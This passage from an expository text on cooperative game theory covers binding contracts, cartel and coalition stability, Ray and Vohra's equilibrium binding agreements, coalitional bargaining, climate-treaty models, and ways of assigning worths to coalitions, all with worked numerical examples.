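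### Contracts signed before play

Players who want to cooperate without merging can change their own payoffs before they play. Fligler studies losing contracts, in which each player agrees to forfeit part of his payoff if he defects, and nobody else receives it. If defectors in the prisoners' dilemma forfeit 2, a player gets 3 by cooperating and 2 by defecting when the other cooperates, and 0 by cooperating and −1 by defecting when the other defects. Cooperating is better in both cases, so both players cooperate and neither pays the penalty.

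In general, the penalty must slightly exceed the most a player could gain by defecting, whatever the others do. This always makes joint cooperation the only Nash equilibrium, but it may not stop groups from deviating together. The three-player game in the table results from such a contract, and two players still gain by switching to B together because one player's switch to B raises the others' payoffs from 8 to 10.

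Fligler's n-player prisoners' dilemma rules this out by requiring that any two players still face a prisoners' dilemma between themselves whatever the others do. A player's defection then always hurts everyone else. Suppose some members of a coalition defect from joint cooperation after everyone has signed. Those who still cooperate lose because others have defected. Each defector gets less than if he had cooperated while the others played the same strategies, and even then he would get no more than when everyone cooperates. Every member of the coalition therefore loses, so payments between them cannot make the deviation profitable. Joint cooperation is a strong equilibrium in the transferable-utility form, and hence an equilibrium of every merged game. Fligler also proves this for players with more than two levels of cooperation.

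A penalty for defecting may not prevent joint deviations if another player receives it, because that player can return part of it to the defector. In one of Fligler's examples, three players get 7, 7 and 11 if all cooperate, and 16, 5 and 3 if only player 1 defects. Suppose player 1 has to pay player 2 a penalty of 10 for defecting. On his own he would get 6, so he would rather cooperate. But player 2 would have 15 and could give 5 back, leaving them with 11 and 10, both better than 7. If player 1 instead forfeits the 10 to nobody, the two have a total of 11, less than the 14 they get by cooperating.

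The contract still needs an enforcer, who has to see what each player did and ensure that the forfeited payoff is lost. The contract would fail if effort were hidden, as in Holmström's teams. The enforcer would also have to refuse requests to waive the penalty, since nobody gains from it once a player has defected.

Players can also commit to actions that depend on what the others do. *Conditional strategy equilibrium* finds that with such commitments, two players can always reach a strong equilibrium, but three sometimes cannot.

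Fligler calls signing a dominant strategy if the contract takes effect only when everyone signs, but defines dominance by comparing the equilibria with and without the contract. Signing is not strictly dominant in the ordinary sense, because a player's signature makes no difference if somebody else refuses. Nobody signing is therefore also an equilibrium. The players then face another coordination game, but since they all prefer that everyone sign, they only need to talk before they decide.

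## Whether the members stay together

A binding agreement stops members from breaking it, but nobody has to sign it. If all three firms in the market merge, they earn 36 in total and can have 12 each instead of the 9 they each earn apart. But if firms 2 and 3 will merge whether or not firm 1 joins, firm 1 earns 16 by staying out. Whether a coalition forms therefore depends on what each player expects the others to do if he stays out.

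### Choosing a coalition before play

In *The Two-Stage Game Approach to Coalition Formation*, players first make membership choices under a given membership rule, and the resulting coalitions then play the merged game. To solve the model, one starts with the second stage, finding the coalitional equilibrium for each coalition structure and dividing each coalition's payoff by a fixed sharing rule. Each combination of membership choices then leads to definite payoffs, so the first stage is an ordinary strategic game with its own Nash equilibria.

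Under the cartel rule, which is the simplest, everyone who chooses to join belongs to one coalition and everyone else stays alone. If the members share equally, the three-firm market has these payoffs:

| Number of firms that join | Payoff of each member | Payoff of each outsider |
|---|---|---|
| 0 or 1 | 9 | 9 |
| 2 | 8 | 16 |
| 3 | 12 | – |

If the other two firms join the coalition, the third gets 16 by staying out and 12 by joining. If only one of them joins, the third gets 9 by staying out and 8 by joining. If neither joins, the third firm's payoff is the same either way. Staying out is never worse than joining, so the firms remain separate.

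d'Aspremont, Jacquemin and colleagues (1983), in *On the stability of collusive price leadership*, introduced the two conditions that economists usually apply to such a coalition. It is internally stable if no member would gain by leaving while the rest stay together, and externally stable if no outsider would gain by joining. A merged pair in the three-firm market is externally stable, because firm 3 would go from 16 to 12 by joining, but it is not internally stable. Full merger fails the internal condition too, so only the separate firms are stable.

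d'Aspremont and colleagues studied a different kind of market, in which a cartel sets the price and the remaining firms take it as given. They proved that a stable cartel always exists if there are finitely many identical firms. A cartel of one firm is internally stable, since a lone price leader can always choose the price that would hold without a leader. If no other firm wants to join it, it is stable. If another firm does want to join, then a cartel of two is internally stable, because the newcomer would not want to go back. The same step leads from two to three and so on, until nobody wants to join or no firms are left outside.

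A stable cartel may be small. In one example, the buyers want n(1 − p) units at price p, where n is the number of firms, and making q units costs a firm q²/2. With four or more firms, the only stable cartel has three members. If there are ten firms, each earns 0.1250 without a cartel. With a cartel of three, each member earns 0.1279 and each outsider 0.1308. A member that left would earn 0.1275, and an outsider that joined would earn 0.1302, so no firm gains by leaving or joining. A cartel of all ten would earn each of them 0.1667.

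A firm stays in this cartel because its departure would lower the price. If the industry had infinitely many tiny firms, one departure would not change the price, so every member would want to leave and no cartel would be stable.

### What those left behind do

Internal stability assumes that the other members stay together after one leaves. Ray and Vohra describe two rules that Sergiu Hart and Mordecai Kurz compared in 1983, one in which the remaining members stay together and one in which they break up into single players. Hart and Kurz also required that no group of players could gain by changing its membership choices together, as in a strong equilibrium.

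These rules give opposite results in the three-firm market. If the remaining members break up, a firm that leaves the full merger gets 9 instead of 12, and two firms that leave together get 8 each, so the full merger is stable. If the remaining members stay together, a firm that leaves the full merger gets 16 instead of 12, and a firm that leaves a merged pair gets 9 instead of 8. Three separate firms would all gain by merging into one, so no coalition structure is stable.

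A contract could impose the break-up rule by lapsing whenever a member leaves. But the remaining members could sign a new contract, so the threat is believable only if they would rather be apart. In the three-firm market they would, since two firms facing a third earn 16 in total if they merge and 18 if they stay separate. It seems better to derive the remaining members' response from their own interests than to fix it by a rule.

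### Leavers who look ahead

Ray and Vohra's equilibrium binding agreement addresses whether the members stay together. All the players start in one negotiating room. Any group may walk out, but it cannot come back or join people from another room. The players in each room sign a binding agreement and play non-cooperatively against the other rooms. Everyone foresees the final outcome.

The definition begins with the coalition structure in which every player is alone. Nobody can break away there, so every Nash equilibrium counts as a binding agreement. It then moves up to structures with larger coalitions. In each of them, every coalition must choose a best response to the others. The outcome is a binding agreement unless some group can block it by breaking away, which requires three things:

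1. The break-up leads to an outcome that is itself a binding agreement for the new coalition structure, so it will last.
2. Every member of the group that leads the break-up gains.
3. If the new structure requires other groups to leave as well, they have a reason to do so. Had any of them stayed, the resulting structure would have no binding agreement, and one of them would lead a move to the same final outcome.

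In the three-firm market, a merged pair has no binding agreement because its members would leave to get 9 each. A firm that left the full merger would therefore end up in a market of three separate firms and get 9, so it stays and gets 12. Coalition-proof equilibrium is also recursive, but its deviators take the outsiders' strategies as given, whereas under binding agreements all the players reconsider their strategies once an agreement breaks down.

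Looking ahead does not always protect the full merger. With five firms, the calculation goes as follows.

| Sizes of the coalitions | Payoff of each member, by coalition | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 4 each | Stable |
| 2, 1, 1, 1 | 2.88; 5.76 for each single firm | The pair splits, for 4 each |
| 3, 1, 1 | 3; 9 for each single firm | The three split, for 4 each |
| 2, 2, 1 | 4.5; 4.5; 9 | Stable |
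| 3, 2 | 5.33; 8 | One of the three leaves, for 9 |
| 4, 1 | 4; 16 | Two of the four leave, for 4.5 each |
| 5 | 7.2 | One firm leaves, for 9 |

If one firm leaves the full merger, the other four divide into two pairs because that raises their payoffs from 4 to 4.5 each. The firm that left then earns 9 instead of 7.2. Ray and Vohra computed all cases up to nine firms and found that the full merger is stable with two, three, four or nine firms but not with five to eight. It is an open question whether a pattern continues beyond nine. A full merger is stable if one departure would set off so many others that the first firm to leave would lose, and unstable if the break-up stops before that point.

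The concept has also been applied to a public good, which everyone enjoys whoever pays for it. Each person gains √y if the group produces y units, and each unit costs 1. In equilibrium only the largest coalition produces. If it has s members, it produces s²/4 units, and its members gain s/4 each while everyone else gains s/2. Three people who cooperate gain 0.75 each. If one leaves, the other two stay together and gain 0.5 each, while the one who left gains 1. Four people who cooperate gain 1 each. If one leaves, a second follows, and the first to leave still gains only 1. Full cooperation is stable only if the number of people is a power of two.

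These failures occur even though the players have complete information and can sign any agreement. Ray and Vohra prove that some games with at least three players, each with at least three strategies, have only inefficient binding agreements, even after small changes in the payoffs. This is why they question the Coase theorem.

The result relies on the rule that coalitions can only break up. After the five firms have divided into two pairs and a single firm, they earn 27 in total. All five would gain by merging again and giving the single firm 10 and the others 6.5 each, but the definition does not allow this. Ray and Vohra call this a serious issue that their model neglects, but they add that the talks would not end there, since a firm with 6.5 could then leave and hope for 9. If coalitions can re-form freely, there may be no stable outcome, as with Hart and Kurz's rule that the remaining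 members stay together. Another assumption is that a group that could trigger several stable outcomes expects the one that is best for itself.

Some models avoid endless renegotiation by fixing the order of moves. In Francis Bloch's *Sequential Formation of Coalitions in Games with Externalities and Fixed Payoff Division* (1996), players form coalitions in sequence, and a coalition cannot change once it has formed. In the three-firm market, a firm that commits to staying alone gets 9, because the other two then prefer not to merge. The first firm to make an offer therefore proposes a merger of all three. Ray and Vohra avoided this approach because the results depend on an arbitrary order of moves.

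### Bargaining under the threat of a breakaway

Equilibrium binding agreements show which coalitions can last but often don't determine how the members divide the payoff. In 2025, Vohra and Ray settled the division by having every coalition use a version of the Nash bargaining solution. They had to decide how that solution should treat what a group could earn by leaving.

Suppose two players divide 10. If they would get 4 and 0 when bargaining breaks down, Nash's solution gives them those payoffs and splits the remaining 6 equally, so they get 7 and 3. Now suppose that both would get nothing from a breakdown, but player 1 can leave at any time for a job that pays 4. An equal split already gives him 5, so his threat to take the job is not credible and doesn't affect the split. If the job paid 6, he would get exactly 6. Vohra and Ray treat a group's threat to leave like this job offer, as a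 constraint on the division. A coalition maximises the product of its members' gains, possibly with unequal weights, among the divisions that no smaller group would reject. A group rejects a division only if all its members would do better by leaving.

For example, suppose three players earn 10 together, players 1 and 2 earn 8 without player 3, and every other group earns nothing. If players 1 and 2 left together, they would get 4 each. The solution gives one of them 4 and the other two players 3 each. This keeps all three together, because the player who gets 4 has no reason to leave and the other member of the pair cannot earn anything without him.

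Their first theorem derives this solution from five axioms. Four adapt standard requirements: rescaling a player's payoffs does not affect the choice, nor does removing options that were not chosen; the solution does not jump when the game changes slightly; and players do not choose an option if another is at least as good for all of them and better for some. The fifth, the expansion axiom, is new. If players choose between two divisions that no group rejects, and one is a solution, there must be some way of scaling up every player's payoff in both, with the threats unchanged, so that the same division remains a solution. Scaling up the payoffs makes the threats relatively smaller, and repeated scaling makes them vanish. The axiom thus implies that threats too weak to rule out a division have no influence on the choice. Vohra and Ray consider it natural and weak. Someone who thinks a good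 outside offer should improve a player's share even when he would not take it has reason to reject the axiom.

In a Nash-in-Nash equilibrium, every coalition uses this solution internally and takes the actions of the other coalitions as given. A group's threat to leave depends on what it would get in the coalition structure that follows, allowing for further break-ups, and the same theory determines that payoff. A structure is viable if it has such an equilibrium. If utility is transferable and each structure has a unique coalitional equilibrium, the merged game first determines each coalition's total payoff, and the members then bargain over how to divide it.

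In the three-firm market with equal costs, a merged pair is not viable, so a firm that leaves the full merger expects 9, less than the 12 it gets by staying. Suppose instead that firm 2 pays 2 per unit. Firms 1 and 2 then earn 16 merged and 14.5 apart, so that pair is viable, as is the pair of firms 2 and 3. Firm 1 or firm 3 can therefore leave the full merger and earn 16 against a pair that stays together. If firm 2 leaves, the other two separate and it earns only 2.25. The full merger earns 36, enough to give each firm what it could earn by leaving, which totals 34.25. The solution with equal weights is 16, 4 and 16. The two efficient firms get larger shares because each would stay merged with firm 2 if the other left.

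A coalition's total payoff isn't always large enough to keep its members together. In one of Vohra and Ray's examples, the price is 23 minus total output and the three firms have unit costs of 1, 3 and 5. All pairs are viable, so a firm that leaves the full merger competes against the other two as a pair. The firms would earn 64, 36 and 21.78 respectively by leaving. These profits add up to 121.78, but the full merger earns only 121, so the largest coalition that can last is a pair.

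One pollution example has three countries. Each unit of pollution control by any country gives each of the three a benefit of 1. If the countries are identical, doing z units costs a country z³/3.

| Coalition structure | Control by each country | Payoff of each country |
|---|---|---|
| All separate | 1 | 2.667 |
| A pair and one outsider | 1.414 in the pair, 1 outside | 2.886 in the pair, 3.495 outside |
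| All together | 1.732 | 3.464 |

If one country leaves, the other two stay together because each would get only 2.667 if they separated. The country that leaves therefore gets 3.495, slightly more than the 3.464 it gets if all three cooperate. Full cooperation fails however the countries differ in size or technology, because the payoffs they could each get by leaving always add up to slightly more than the total from cooperating. Large losses from a break-up would deter countries from leaving, but here the loss from one departure is too small to do so.

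In their third example, three identical firms race to make a discovery worth 1, and partners make each other's research more productive. If this effect is strong, two partners nearly always beat the third firm and can expect more than 1/3 each. A merger of all three earns at most 1, so it cannot give every firm that much. The merger survives if two firms get what they would earn as a pair and the third gets the rest, because every possible pair then includes a firm that would not gain by leaving.

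When coalitions do not affect each other's payoffs, the results are much more favourable to cooperation. A second theorem, for cases where the feasible payoffs form convex sets, shows that one can test threats by assuming that each group would divide its payoff by the unconstrained Nash solution. A third theorem assumes transferable utility and bargaining weights that are consistent across coalitions. Under these assumptions, full cooperation is viable if the grand coalition earns at least as much as any two separate groups together, even if the core is empty. For example, if any two of three players can earn 8 and all three can earn 10, the core is empty because giving every pair at least 8 would take 12 in total. The coalitional Nash solution is 4, 4 and 2. A fourth theorem shows that with equal weights, no division of the same total that withstands the threats is more equal than the coalitional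 Nash solution.

The third theorem holds because a breakaway pair must also use the Nash solution, which gives its members 4 each. If a pair could choose any split, the player who gets 2 could offer a partner 4.5 and keep 3.5. This restriction is reasonable if everyone accepts the same norm of bargaining, but less so for a player about to leave because of his share. The theory also keeps the older restriction that breakaway groups cannot join outsiders.

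### How the sharing rule decides who joins

In the market with unequal costs, firm 1 would refuse to join a pair that split its payoff equally, but both firms would join one that gave them 13 and 3. In general, some division makes a coalition internally stable if and only if its total payoff covers the sum of what each member would earn by leaving on its own. With equal costs no division works, because all three firms together would need 48 (16 each) and a pair would need 18, which is more than either coalition earns. *The Two-Stage Game Approach to Coalition Formation* notes that such "optimal sharing" does not fit the basic two-stage model, since nobody can work out the shares before solving the game.

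Augustine, Chen and colleagues (2010), in *Dynamics of Profit-Sharing Games*, fix the sharing rule in advance and let workers move between teams whenever this raises their pay. They assume that an extra member adds less to a large team than to a small one, and that no team affects another's profit. They compare three rules, which pay each member either what he adds to his current team, what he added when he joined, or his Shapley value within the team.

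Suppose firm A earns 10 with one worker and 14 with two, firm B earns 6 with one worker and 8 with two, and a first worker is already at A. These are the second worker's options:

| Sharing rule | Pay at A | Pay at B | Total profit after he chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| What he adds now | 4 | 6 | 16 |
| What he added on joining | 4 | 6 | 16 |
| Shapley value | 7 | 6 | 14 |

Under the Shapley rule, two workers at A each get 7, so the second worker joins A although he would add more profit at B. Under the other two rules he joins B, but both rules have drawbacks if two people do work at A. Paying each worker the profit A would lose if he left would distribute only 8 of the 14. Paying each worker the profit he added when he joined would give one of them 10 and the other 4 for the same work. Augustine and colleagues prove that under each of the three rules the workers can always reach a pure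 equilibrium, and that every equilibrium earns at least half of the highest possible total profit.

Shares can also determine who has to leave. Zhu and Han (2026), in *Split-Merge Dynamics for Shapley-Fair Coalition Formation*, study a process that alternates between splits and mergers. A coalition expels every member with a negative Shapley value, that is, every member who on average lowers the worth of the group he joins. If any remaining member then has a negative value in the smaller coalition, the whole coalition dissolves into single players. Coalitions then merge whenever this raises their total worth. The process stops when nobody has a negative value and no two coalitions would gain by merging. In a simulation with ten players, it reached such a state after one split, with one coalition of three and seven single players.

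Zhu and Han conclude that the process always ends either in a state of rest or in an endless cycle. Cycles are easy to construct. Let player 2 be worth 10 alone or with player 3, let all three be worth 11, and let every other coalition be worth nothing. In the coalition of all three, player 1's Shapley value is −4/3, because joining player 2 without player 3 reduces the coalition's worth from 10 to 0. The others expel him, then merge with him again because 11 is more than 10, and the cycle repeats forever. Zhu and Han's proof assumes that a merger never makes anyone's Shapley value negative, which is false in this example, so their general conclusion needs another argument.

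The rule for splitting is also weak because it detects members who harm the group but not those who would rather leave. Two players who are worth 5 each alone and 2 together have Shapley values of 1 in their joint coalition. Neither value is negative, so the process leaves them together, although each would get 5 alone.

### Climate treaties

Countries that negotiate over emissions are strongly tempted to stay outside a treaty, because everyone benefits from it whether or not they have signed. *Stability of Climate Coalitions in a Cartel Formation Game* (van Ierland, Finus and Dellink, 2003) applies internal and external stability to a climate model with twelve world regions. A simplified version with twelve identical regions shows how large a stable treaty can be. Each unit of emissions cut gives every region a benefit of 1, and cutting q units costs a region q²/2. An outsider cuts 1 unit.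 The members of a treaty with k members count the benefit to all of them, so each member cuts k units.

| Members of the treaty | Total cuts | Payoff of each member | Payoff of each outsider | Payoff of a member who leaves alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 | – | 11.5 | – |
| 2 | 14 | 12 | 13.5 | 11.5 |
| 3 | 18 | 13.5 | 17.5 | 13.5 |
| 4 | 24 | 16 | 23.5 | 17.5 |
| 8 | 68 | 36 | 67.5 | 53.5 |
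| 12 | 144 | 72 | – | 121.5 |

In a treaty with k members, each member gets k²/2 + 12 − k and would get (k − 1)² + 12 − k + 1/2 by leaving. Staying is at least as good only if (k − 1)(k − 3) ≤ 0, so a stable treaty has at most three members. This limit doesn't depend on the number of regions, which cancels out. A three-member treaty raises the average payoff from 11.5 without a treaty to 16.5, and this increase is about 8% of the possible gain. If the cost is z³/3, as in the pollution example, the same test allows only two members.

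In the model, each member cuts emissions by as much as would be best for all members together, so the limit on membership applies to agreements that require deep joint cuts. The Paris Agreement of 2015 lets each country set its own target, so the fact that nearly every country has joined it does not refute the model.

Larger treaties can be stable if regions foresee how others will respond to a departure. Suppose there can be only one treaty, its members share equally, regions leave one at a time, and a region that is indifferent stays. A treaty of four still fails, because the other three would stay together if one left. But if a region leaves a treaty of five, another follows and three remain. The first to leave gets 17.5, less than the 19.5 it had as a member, so five is a stable size. By the same reasoning, the stable sizes up to twelve are 2, 3, 5, 8 and 12. If a region leaves the treaty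 of all twelve, three others follow and eight remain. The first to leave gets 67.5 instead of 72, so full cooperation is stable. Full cooperation would not be stable with eleven or thirteen regions.

The leaver loses only at the end of this process. Just after leaving, while the other eleven still cooperate, he gets 121.5 instead of 72. If governments take years to withdraw from a treaty, he may gain more in that time than he loses later, and the prospect of further departures would then not keep him in.

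## Putting a number on each coalition

A firm's payoff after leaving a coalition depends on what the others do next, but a coalitional game gives each coalition S a single worth, v(S). A theorist must therefore compute these worths before finding the core or the Shapley value of a strategic game. The usual method is to treat S as a single player against the outsiders, which requires an assumption about how the outsiders behave.

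### Von Neumann and Morgenstern's method

Von Neumann and Morgenstern treat the coalition S as one player and everybody else as a second player whose only aim is to minimise S's payoff. The second player's payoff is minus that of S, whatever the outsiders' payoffs were in the original game, so the new game is zero-sum. If both players can randomise, the minmax theorem implies that this game has a value, which is the highest average payoff S can guarantee itself. That value is v(S). The grand coalition N has no opponent, so v(N) is the largest total payoff in the original game.

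Carpente and colleagues apply the method to their α and β game, in which all three players get 1 if the number of βs is even. Player 1's payoffs against the other two are:

| Player 1 | Others choose α, α | β, α | α, β | β, β |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| β | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

If player 1 tosses a fair coin, the number of βs is even with probability 1/2 whatever the others do, so he can guarantee an expected payoff of 1/2. If one of the others tosses a fair coin, he can't get more than that, so a single player is worth 1/2. A merged pair faces the same problem with a prize of 2 instead of 1, so it is worth 1. All three together can choose α and get 3. Giving each player 1 is therefore in the core.

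Coalitional games computed in this way are always superadditive. Suppose S and T have no members in common and each has a joint strategy that guarantees its worth. If they merge, they can play both strategies at once. S's strategy guarantees its worth whatever T does, and the same holds for T's strategy, so together they guarantee at least the sum of their worths.

The core can still be empty. One of Carpente and colleagues' examples amounts to a game in which each of three players names one of the others, and two players who name each other get 1 each. A player alone is worth nothing, since the other two can name each other. Any pair is worth 2, and so is the group of all three, so the core is empty for the same reason as in the three-party parliament.

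### Coalitions that don't randomise

The method assumes that a coalition can randomise over joint strategies and that it judges a lottery by its average payoff. Carpente and colleagues propose a variant for cases in which this is implausible. S picks one joint strategy without randomising. The worth of S is then the lower value of the zero-sum game, which is the most S can guarantee itself whatever the outsiders do.

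In the α and β game, the lower value is 0 for a single player or a pair, because the outsiders can always make the number of βs odd. All three players together still get 3, so every division of the 3 that gives nobody a negative amount is now in the core. The variant never gives a coalition more than von Neumann and Morgenstern's method does, and its coalitional games are also superadditive.

The upper value of a coalition S is what it would get if the outsiders had to commit first and S could reply. Here that is 1 for one player and 2 for a pair. In a follow-up, Carpente, Casas-Mendez and colleagues (2005) give each coalition the whole interval from its lower to its upper value, here 0 to 1 for one player and 0 to 2 for a pair. Game theorists also call the lower value the alpha worth and the upper value the beta worth. The two are equal when both sides can randomise.

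*On benefits of cooperation under strategic power* (Fiestras-Janeiro, García-Jurado and colleagues, 2024) takes a maxmin approach to a model in which each combination of strategies leads to a coalitional game instead of one payoff per player.

### Merge invariance

Carpente and colleagues also ask which requirements single out each method. For von Neumann and Morgenstern's they list five axioms:

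| Axiom | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Individual objectivity | A player who gets c whatever anyone does is worth c. |
| Monotonicity | If a player's payoffs rise or stay the same everywhere, his worth doesn't fall. |
| Irrelevance of dominated strategies | A player's worth doesn't change if he loses a strategy that some mixture of his other strategies always matches or beats. |
| Irrelevance of dominated threats | A player's worth doesn't change if someone else loses a strategy, provided that some mixture of that person's other strategies always hurts the player at least as much. |
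| Merge invariance | The worth of S in the game g equals the worth of the merged player p(S) in the merged game g(S). |

The variant without randomisation needs different versions of the two irrelevance axioms. A player's own strategy is irrelevant only if a single other strategy always does at least as well. The test for threats is looser. A threat is irrelevant if, whatever everyone else does, the player making it has another strategy that hurts at least as much, and that strategy can depend on what the others do.

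The following example shows why the axiom on a player's own strategies has to change. Suppose a player chooses between a row that gives him 5 or 0, depending on his opponent's choice, and a row that gives him 1 or 4. Adding a third row that gives 3 or 2 does not help him if he can randomise, because a coin toss between the first two rows already gives 3 or 2 on average. He can guarantee 2.5 with or without the third row. If he cannot randomise, the third row raises his guarantee from 1 to 2.

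The first four axioms apply only to individual players, so a method could satisfy them all by giving each player the right worth and every pair a worth of zero. Merge invariance rules this out by treating each coalition as a single player, to whom the other axioms then apply. Carpente and colleagues argue that a coalition in a coalitional game already acts in its joint interest, so it should gain nothing by formally becoming one player.

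The uniqueness proof for the variant without randomisation starts from this axiom. Let w be the lower value for S, and let x be a joint strategy that guarantees it.

1. Replace S by p(S). Merge invariance says that the worth stays the same.
2. Reduce every payoff of p(S) above w to w. By monotonicity, the worth cannot rise.
3. Strategy x now pays exactly w against everything, and no other strategy ever pays more. Delete all the others.
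4. The outsiders' strategies now all do the same harm. Delete all but one for each outsider.
5. One combination of strategies is left, and it pays w, so by individual objectivity the worth is w.

The original worth was therefore at least w. To show that it was at most w, the proof gives each outsider in turn an extra strategy that is as harmful to p(S) as the worst of his old ones. The axiom on threats implies that this leaves the worth unchanged. The proof then raises every payoff below w to w and deletes the outsiders' old strategies, so p(S) gets w whatever it does.

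The axiom on threats implies that the outsiders act together against S, though no axiom states this directly. Under that axiom, a player's worth depends only on the most harmful things others could do to him.

Carpente and colleagues prove only this theorem in the 2003 paper and say that the proof for von Neumann and Morgenstern's method is similar. With two or more outsiders, however, the five axioms do not single out that method. They are also satisfied by a method in which the outsiders randomise separately to hold S down and S then gives its best reply. The two methods give different results in the matching game with two team-mates and an opponent, if the opponent gets 1 whenever the team fails to match him. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's method makes him worth 1/2, because the merged outsiders can randomise together. If they randomise separately, they can only hold him to 3/4. The theorem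 for von Neumann and Morgenstern's method becomes true if one adds an axiom that merging the outsiders doesn't change the worth of S either.

### Would outsiders really do their worst?

In a zero-sum game, the outsiders gain whatever S loses, so hurting S is in their interest. Ray and Vohra (2013) note in *Coalition Formation* that von Neumann and Morgenstern used the method mainly for such games, and that Robert Aumann and Bezalel Peleg extended it to other games around 1960. The method also works well in the prisoners' dilemma, which isn't zero-sum, because defecting is both best for the player who does it and most harmful to the other. A single player is therefore worth 1, and the pair is worth 6.

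In the α and β game, by contrast, all three players always get the same payoff, so two outsiders who hold player 1 to 1/2 also give up half of their own payoff. In the three-firm market, outsiders can always make 12 units and drive the price to zero, so a single firm and a pair are both worth 0 under this rule.

Ray and Vohra (1999) pointed out that, in a cartel of all three firms, a member who believed in these worths would accept any share that wasn't negative. They called this "clearly absurd". The core contains every division of the 36 into non-negative shares, including the one that gives all of it to firm 1. Chander and Tulkens (1997), in *The Core of an Economy with Multilateral Environmental Externalities*, report the same problem in Karl-Göran Mäler's model of acid rain. Mäler put no limit on emissions, so outsiders could do unlimited harm to any group of countries that left, and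 the core therefore contained every efficient outcome.

The pessimistic worth also depends on what outsiders could do but would never want to. Suppose each of the three factories can make at most 4 units. This limit has no effect on the market, since no factory needs to make more than 4 in a coalitional equilibrium of any coalition structure. But it raises the worth of one firm from 0 to 4 and that of a pair from 0 to 16, because outsiders can no longer flood the market.

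Pessimism has two things in its favour. A zero-sum game has only one value, so the theorist never has to choose between equilibria. And the number is a correct answer to the question of what S can guarantee. The difficulty comes when a theorist uses it to predict who would leave a coalition, since people decide that by what they expect to happen. (One could also let outsiders' losses count against them, by measuring how far the coalition's payoff exceeds theirs.)

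### Outsiders who look after themselves

Chander and Tulkens propose that each outsider plays separately and chooses its own best reply, rather than attacking S or keeping its strategy fixed. S chooses a joint best reply, "acting as one individual player". The worth of S is its payoff in the Nash equilibrium of this merged game, g(S). They call the list of these worths the gamma characteristic function.

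The rule gives a coalition a definite number only if its equilibrium payoff is unique. Chander and Tulkens prove that their economy, in which countries pollute each other, has only one Nash equilibrium when the countries act separately. In the α and β game the rule is ambiguous, because a merged pair gets 2 in some equilibria and 1 in the equilibrium where both sides choose by tossing a coin.

The main result is that the core of the gamma game is never empty in the model economy. The proof constructs a plan of emission cuts and payments between countries, and shows that no group could do better by leaving if the countries outside the group then acted separately.

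The delta rule assumes instead that all the outsiders merge, so S faces a single opponent that maximises its own total payoff. The names gamma and delta come from Hart and Kurz's *Endogenous Formation of Coalitions* (1983), in which each player chooses the coalition he wants to belong to. Abe (2019), in *Stable Coalition Structures*, illustrates the two original models with an example in which players 1 and 2 choose {1, 2, 3} and player 3 chooses {2, 3}. Under gamma, a coalition forms only if all its members have chosen it, so all three players end up alone. Under delta, players who chose the same coalition stay together, so 1 and 2 form a pair.

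These are models of how coalitions form, and they don't always match the rules for computing worths. Suppose eight players start in the coalitions {1, 2, 3}, {4, 5, 6} and {7, 8}, and players 3 and 4 leave to form a pair. In Hart and Kurz's gamma model, players 1, 2, 5 and 6 end up alone, but 7 and 8 stay together because nobody left their coalition. Chander and Tulkens' rule would separate 7 and 8 as well. The two give the same result if everyone starts in the grand coalition.

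Another assumption is that the outsiders keep the strategies they had before S formed. Some papers also use the name "delta rule" for this assumption, which can cause confusion. Chander and Tulkens reject it because the outsiders' old strategies may no longer be best replies once S has changed its own.

The gamma and delta rules both satisfy merge invariance, meaning that a coalition S has the same worth whether or not its members are merged into one player first. They differ from von Neumann and Morgenstern's pessimistic rule in how they treat threats. If firm 3 had to make exactly 12 units, the pessimistic worth of the other two would remain 0, but their gamma worth would fall from 16 to 0.

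### The three-firm market under each rule

All the payoffs needed for the comparison come from the merged games of the market.

| What the outsiders do | Worth of one firm | Worth of two firms | Worth of three firms | Core |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do the most harm they can | 0 | 0 | 36 | Any division without negative shares |
| Play separately (gamma) | 9 | 16 | 36 | Any division that gives each firm at least 9 |
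| Keep making 3 units each | 9 | 20.25 | 36 | Any division that gives each firm between 9 and 15.75 |
| Merge (delta) | 16 | 16 | 36 | Empty |

Since the firms are identical, the core is empty unless it contains the equal split. If some division is in the core, so are the versions in which the firms swap places, and so is the average of all of these, which is the equal split. The equal split gives each firm 12 and each pair 24, which is enough under the first three rules but not under delta, where each firm would insist on 16.

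The gamma and delta rows differ only in the worth of a single firm. A pair is worth 16 in both rows because it faces only one outsider, who has nobody to merge with. When a single firm is worth 9, the cartel can divide its profits so that no group wants to leave, but when it is worth 16, no division can hold the cartel together. The result depends heavily on the assumption about outsiders, which is easy to overlook in a paper that starts from a characteristic function.

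The three-country pollution example shows the same thing by a smaller margin. Under gamma, the equal split is in the core. Under delta, the core is empty because the countries' total is about 0.09 less than the sum of what each could get by leaving.

Ray and Vohra (1999) argue that the outsiders' own interests should determine which assumption is right. In the three-firm market this favours gamma, since two firms left behind would rather separate. Ray and Vohra contrast this with a public good, where three people who cooperate get 1 each. If one of them leaves, the other two get 0.25 each by staying together and 0 by separating, so they stay together and the one who left gets 2, as under delta. Since each of the three could get 2 by leaving, they won't agree to share a total of 3.

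In other cases neither rule fits. A firm that leaves a merger of five earns 9, but it would earn 4 under the gamma rule and 16 under the delta rule. In the market where firm 2 has the higher cost, the firm that leaves earns the delta amount if it is firm 1 or firm 3 and the gamma amount if it is firm 2.

*The Gamma-Core and Coalition Formation* (Chander 2003) defends the gamma rule on the assumption that coalitions can merge and break up freely and care only about the final outcome. Other theorists derive the outsiders' response from the core. Once S has left, the remaining players form whichever coalitions the core of their smaller game allows, and S gets its payoff in the resulting coalition structure. This version, the recursive core, gives S no definite worth if the smaller game has an empty core, because it then makes no prediction about the outsiders.

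### Keeping the whole coalition structure

Instead of choosing a single number for each coalition, a theorist can record a separate worth for it in every coalition structure that contains it. The list of these numbers is called a partition function, which Robert Thrall and William Lucas introduced in 1963. If each coalition has a unique coalitional equilibrium payoff in every structure that contains it, the merged games determine the whole function. In the three-firm market, for example, one firm is worth 9 if the other two are separate and 16 if they have merged.

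The gamma rule selects from these numbers the worth of S when all the outsiders are alone, and the delta rule selects its worth when they form one coalition. *Coalition Formation in Games with Externalities* (Montero 2021) describes two other rules. A pessimistic coalition expects the outsiders to group themselves in the way that is worst for it, and an optimistic one expects the way that is best. In the three-firm market, a single firm is worth 9 under the pessimistic rule and 16 under the optimistic one. Assuming the worst about how outsiders group themselves is thus much less pessimistic than assuming the worst about what they do, which gave 0.

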